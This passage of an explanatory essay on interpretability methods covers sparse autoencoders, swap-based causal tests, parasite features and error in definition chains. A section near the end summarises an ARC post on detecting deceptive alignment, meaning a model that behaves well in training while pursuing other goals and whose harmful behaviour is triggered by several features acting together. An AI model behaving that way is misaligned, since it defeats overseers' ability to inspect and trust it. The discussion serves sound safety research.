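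So the weekday circle seems to consist of seven separate states, as we might expect of a concept with seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous concepts such as colour behave differently. They also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents cyclic concepts in a circle but doesn't use the circle to compute. According to the study's title, Llama uses base-10 addition instead.

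The circle formed by the days of the week has a short definition: day number k lies at an angle of k × 360/7 degrees. The only difficulty is that a dictionary of single directions has no entry for an angle.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) studies how SAEs represent curved features, including colour, age and temperature. An SAE could use a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the whole curve, or many latents that each respond to one stretch of it. In practice, SAEs mix the two, with too many latents for some stretches and overlap in what the latents respond to. Someone who reads these latents one at a time might label them "chilly", "mild" and "room temperature" without noticing that they belong to one scale.

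Bhalla and colleagues also prove that a fixed group of latents is enough under certain conditions. One condition is that no two directions in the dictionary overlap by more than 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions the curve needs. For a circle, this limit is 1/3. Seven latents spaced evenly around the circle overlap with their neighbours by 0.62, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

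Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't mean an SAE has described a curve in a way people can use. Bhalla and colleagues recover some curves afterwards by looking for groups of latents that activate together unusually often or unusually rarely. They consider this unreliable but the best option for now.

### What the copy leaves out

An SAE's copy of an activation always leaves something out, which attribution graphs represent as error nodes. The usual score makes this error look small. Suppose a language model has a prediction loss of 2.0. The loss rises to 2.5 when an SAE's copies replace one layer's activations, and to 12 when those activations are deleted. The SAE then "recovers" (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2) = 95% of the loss.

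The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much computing power it would take to train a model that is only as good as the damaged one. Loss falls slowly as training compute increases. If ten times as much compute lowers loss by 10%, lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0 takes about 130 times as much. By this measure, the best SAE that Bushnaq knew of, made by OpenAI for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute. He guessed that for most other SAEs the figure is between 1% and 10%, or less.

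Levinson found a smaller effect in 2026. The ordinary autoencoder for GPT-2 large raised the loss by 2.5%, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in compute under the same assumption. But GPT-2 large is a small, old model, and this result used copies for only one layer. A definition chain that runs through several layers would need copies at each of them.

What an autoencoder fails to reconstruct may still have a short definition. In the autoencoders of Leask and colleagues, the error kept falling as the dictionary grew, so at least some of what the small dictionaries missed was features they had no entry for. We don't know how much of the rest would have short definitions.

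### Many small rules

Some behaviour may come from many weak rules of thumb. The "nobody" neurons that Mu and Andreas found follow such rules, and the many small, unexplained weights in InceptionV1's curve detectors may be another sign of them.

Shortening a definition can make it much less accurate when the concept depends on many weak rules. Suppose a network decides whether a review is positive by a majority vote of 101 rules, such as "contains the word 'loved'". Each rule is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The full vote is right about 98% of the time, but a definition that keeps only five of the rules is right about 68% of the time. At 10 bits per rule, the five-rule definition takes 50 bits and the full one takes 1,010.

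Every rule in the full definition is readable, and so is the vote, but no small set of rules accounts for most of the result. An intermediate concept would help if the rules had something in common. For example, 30 of them might be forms of "the writer recommends it". Otherwise, the definition stays long.

Nobody has measured how much of a large model's behaviour depends on concepts that no short definition fits. Researchers publish the circuits they understand, and they are much less likely to understand a circuit with 101 weak parts than one with four strong parts.

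### Elephants and attributes

Bushnaq also describes a case in which the definitions are short but don't fit in one dictionary. A hypothetical language model has a direction for each of 1,000 animals. These directions all lie in a 50-dimensional space, which also has a direction for each of 50 attributes, such as furriness and size. An elephant is then a particular setting of the 50 attributes.

Some of the model's circuits look up facts about elephants, so they read along the elephant direction. Others use a single attribute, such as furriness when working out that an animal is bad for someone with allergies. Circuits about houses or economies may also use the size direction.

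An activation a in this space can be written in two ways:

a = Σ (animal strength × animal direction) = Σ (attribute strength × attribute direction).

Each sum is complete by itself, so adding them together gives 2a. A dictionary that contains both sets of directions can still copy the activation if it halves all the strengths, but then neither half equals the quantity that the circuits use. The connections look like this:

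| Dictionary | Circuit for facts about elephants | Circuit that uses size |
|---|---|---|
| Animals only | one connection | up to 1,000 |
| Attributes only | 50 | one connection |
| Both, at half strength | one, plus 50 weak ones | one, plus up to 1,000 weak ones |

If all 50 attributes matter equally for elephants, each has a weight of 1/√50, or about 0.14, in the elephant direction. An elephant then has a strength of 0.14 on each attribute, and the circuit multiplies this by its own weight of 0.14. Each attribute contributes 0.02, and the 50 contributions add up to 1. Every connection is small, so a search that discards small connections would discard the whole circuit.

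In the discussion, someone objected that the attributes are the real units and that "elephant" is just a name for attributes that occur together, like "blue square". They also thought such a model couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq accepted that an animal in this model always comes with its attributes. But some circuits still respond specifically to the elephant direction, and describing them through 50 attributes makes them nearly impossible to recognise.

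The objection reasonably describes what the vectors consist of, but Bushnaq is right about the computation. He suspects such cases are common in language models, because there is little reason for different circuits to use the same directions. He calls this a guess, and nobody has shown how often they occur.

The example is a bigger problem for dictionaries than for definition chains, because only a dictionary's entries have to add up to the activation. A chain can define "elephant" once, in terms of 50 attributes, and then use either the animal or the attributes in later steps. The definition is long, but a library needs to store it only once. Bushnaq instead suggests starting from the circuits, by splitting up the weights and seeing which directions each part reads.

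### Testing a definition by swapping its parts

A short definition can also look right but be wrong. The most common test changes one of the definition's intermediate concepts. For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of letters and computes whether the letters match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed definition has two intermediate concepts, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches".

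For A, A, B, C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. In D, E, F, F, the first pair doesn't match. Suppose a researcher takes the part of the activation that is thought to encode whether the first pair matches, and copies it from the second input into the first. The network should then treat neither pair as matching and output yes. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

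The researcher rarely knows which numbers in the activation hold the concept. An *alignment map* therefore translates the activation into a new list of numbers in which the concept has its own entries, and translates it back after the swap. Training finds the map that makes the swaps work best. Researchers usually allow the map only to rotate the activation, which assumes that the network stores concepts along directions.

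In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test becomes meaningless without such a limit. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, every network fits every algorithm for its task under fairly mild conditions, mainly that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. The map can then in effect do the computation that the test is supposed to find in the network, by identifying the input, computing the algorithm's answer and selecting an activation that makes the network give that answer.

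This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate concept, the order in which the names appear. This algorithm fitted language models with random weights almost perfectly when the map was complicated, although those models can't do the task at all. With a linear map, the fit was close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

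Testing on new cases exposes some of these false matches. The map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names absent from its training data. Another option is to allow only linear maps, which may exclude few true matches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do.

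A linear map can be misleading too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Suppose the gender neuron is at −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the verb direction is at −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1). The alignment map treats the diagonal between the two axes as the concept. An activation's position along the diagonal depends only on the sum of its two numbers, which is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. To give the man's activation the woman's sum, the swap adds 3 to each number and produces (0, 2). The verb changes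 to "are", which makes it look as if the model uses plural verbs after women.

The false concept uses one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and the map links the two. Sutter and colleagues found such *parasite features* in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful definition. In the example, a second test would reveal the problem, because changing the gender neuron alone, from (−3, −1) to (3, −1), leaves the verb unchanged.

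### Rivals and controls

Two contradictory definitions can also both pass. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions two apparently valid but incompatible explanations of how the same model does the same task, one published by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and the other by Stander and colleagues in 2024.

Rival circuits can give the same output on every ordinary input, like the two versions of the leap-year rule. Choosing between them requires finding an intervention that gives different results for each. A definition that has never been compared with a rival has been tested less strictly.

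A network with random weights is also a useful control for SAEs. Each word enters a language model as its own list of numbers, and random layers may preserve much of the difference between words. An SAE trained on such a network could therefore find a readable latent for "river", even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. La Rosa and colleagues similarly found that some labels for weak activations in image networks also appeared with random weights. A readable latent is good evidence of a learned concept only if it scores clearly better than latents from an untrained copy of the network.

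### Ten steps at 95%

A chain can fail even if each of its steps passes its tests. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right on about 60% of inputs (0.95¹⁰). For the whole chain to reach 95%, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

The chain's accuracy depends heavily on whether its steps fail independently. If all ten steps fail on the same unusual inputs, the whole chain is right 95% of the time, but all ten are right only half the time if no two ever fail on the same input. In a chain like the one for parity, where each wrong step flips the final answer, two mistakes cancel, so the answer is right on 67% of inputs when errors are independent.

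Researchers can get very different results depending on how they test a step in the chain. If they give the step the network's true values for the earlier concepts, they measure that step alone. If they give it the chain's own predictions, they also measure the errors it inherits from earlier steps. A chain meant to replace the network's computation needs the second kind of test.

### Simple parts that act together

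The post from ARC raises a different objection. One aim it discusses is detecting *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. Examining a model one neuron at a time would not show that it is safe, because a single neuron is too simple to deceive anyone and deception would lie in how the neurons work together. The same is true of any behaviour that depends on interaction between neurons.

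Suppose ten concepts are each active on 10% of inputs, and the model does something harmful when all ten are active at once. This happens on one input in ten billion if the concepts are independent, but it could happen on one input in ten if the same trigger activates them all. The ten separate definitions might be correct and easy to read in both cases.

According to the post, the parts have to be independent as well as simple. Many of ARC's methods estimate a model's behaviour as a sum of terms that look uncorrelated, given everything known so far. The post illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, each scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. Suppose someone checks 100 of them and the scores add up to 20. Ordinary sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it estimates the average score of all the numbers as 20/100 =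 0.2. ARC's approach treats the unchecked scores as unrelated and zero on average, so it estimates 20/2³⁰, which is almost zero.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the scores do have a hidden connection. It then needs advice about that connection, which someone would first have to find in a trained network. According to the post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind.

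The objection is strongest against a bare list of features. A definition chain describes interactions, because each step defines a concept by combining earlier ones, but it describes them only a few at a time. A reader could understand every definition in a chain of thousands and still miss how distant ones interact, just as a programmer can understand every line of a large program and still miss a fault that appears when two distant parts run together.

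### Definitions with known limits

One way to handle these problems is to accept definitions that are sometimes wrong, with a limit on how often. This doesn't help much for random functions. With six switches, definitions of up to 40 bits fit only about one function in 190, even if each may be wrong on up to three of the 64 settings. With ten switches, almost every function needs a definition longer than 500 bits to be right on 90% of the settings. Tolerating errors mostly helps with concepts that already have a simple core.

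The limit on errors also has to apply to the right inputs. If a concept is present in 1% of texts, a definition that never applies is right for 99% of them. It would be more useful to count the texts with the concept that a definition misses and the texts without it that the definition wrongly includes.

Another option is a rule with a list of exceptions. The English past tense adds "-ed" to the verb, except in "went", "took" and a couple of hundred others. This is far shorter than listing the past tense of every verb. For the six switches, the plain table takes 64 bits. A 20-bit rule with four exceptions takes about 45 bits, including 6 to encode the number of exceptions, but with 16 exceptions it takes about 75, which is longer than the table.

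The danger is that exceptions can save any bad definition. *Evaluating Explanations* offers a way to judge them, which scores an explanation E by

log(probability of the observed data given E) − complexity of E.

With logarithms to base 2 and complexity in bits, an exception that takes 10 bits is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. Suppose the old rule gave a surprising observation a probability of 1/100, and the exception raises this to nearly 1. The data are then about 100 times as probable, which isn't enough. If the exception explains two such observations, the data are about 10,000 times as probable, and the exception is worth adding.

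The last option is to end the chain at a term that people can use but not define. For example, "looks like a face" can be a base term if the network picks out the same pictures as people do, including odd cases such as masks and electrical sockets. The chain then doesn't explain how the network recognises faces, but it can explain what the network does after recognising one. If the network classifies the odd cases differently from people, it has a different concept, and calling it "face" would hide the difference.
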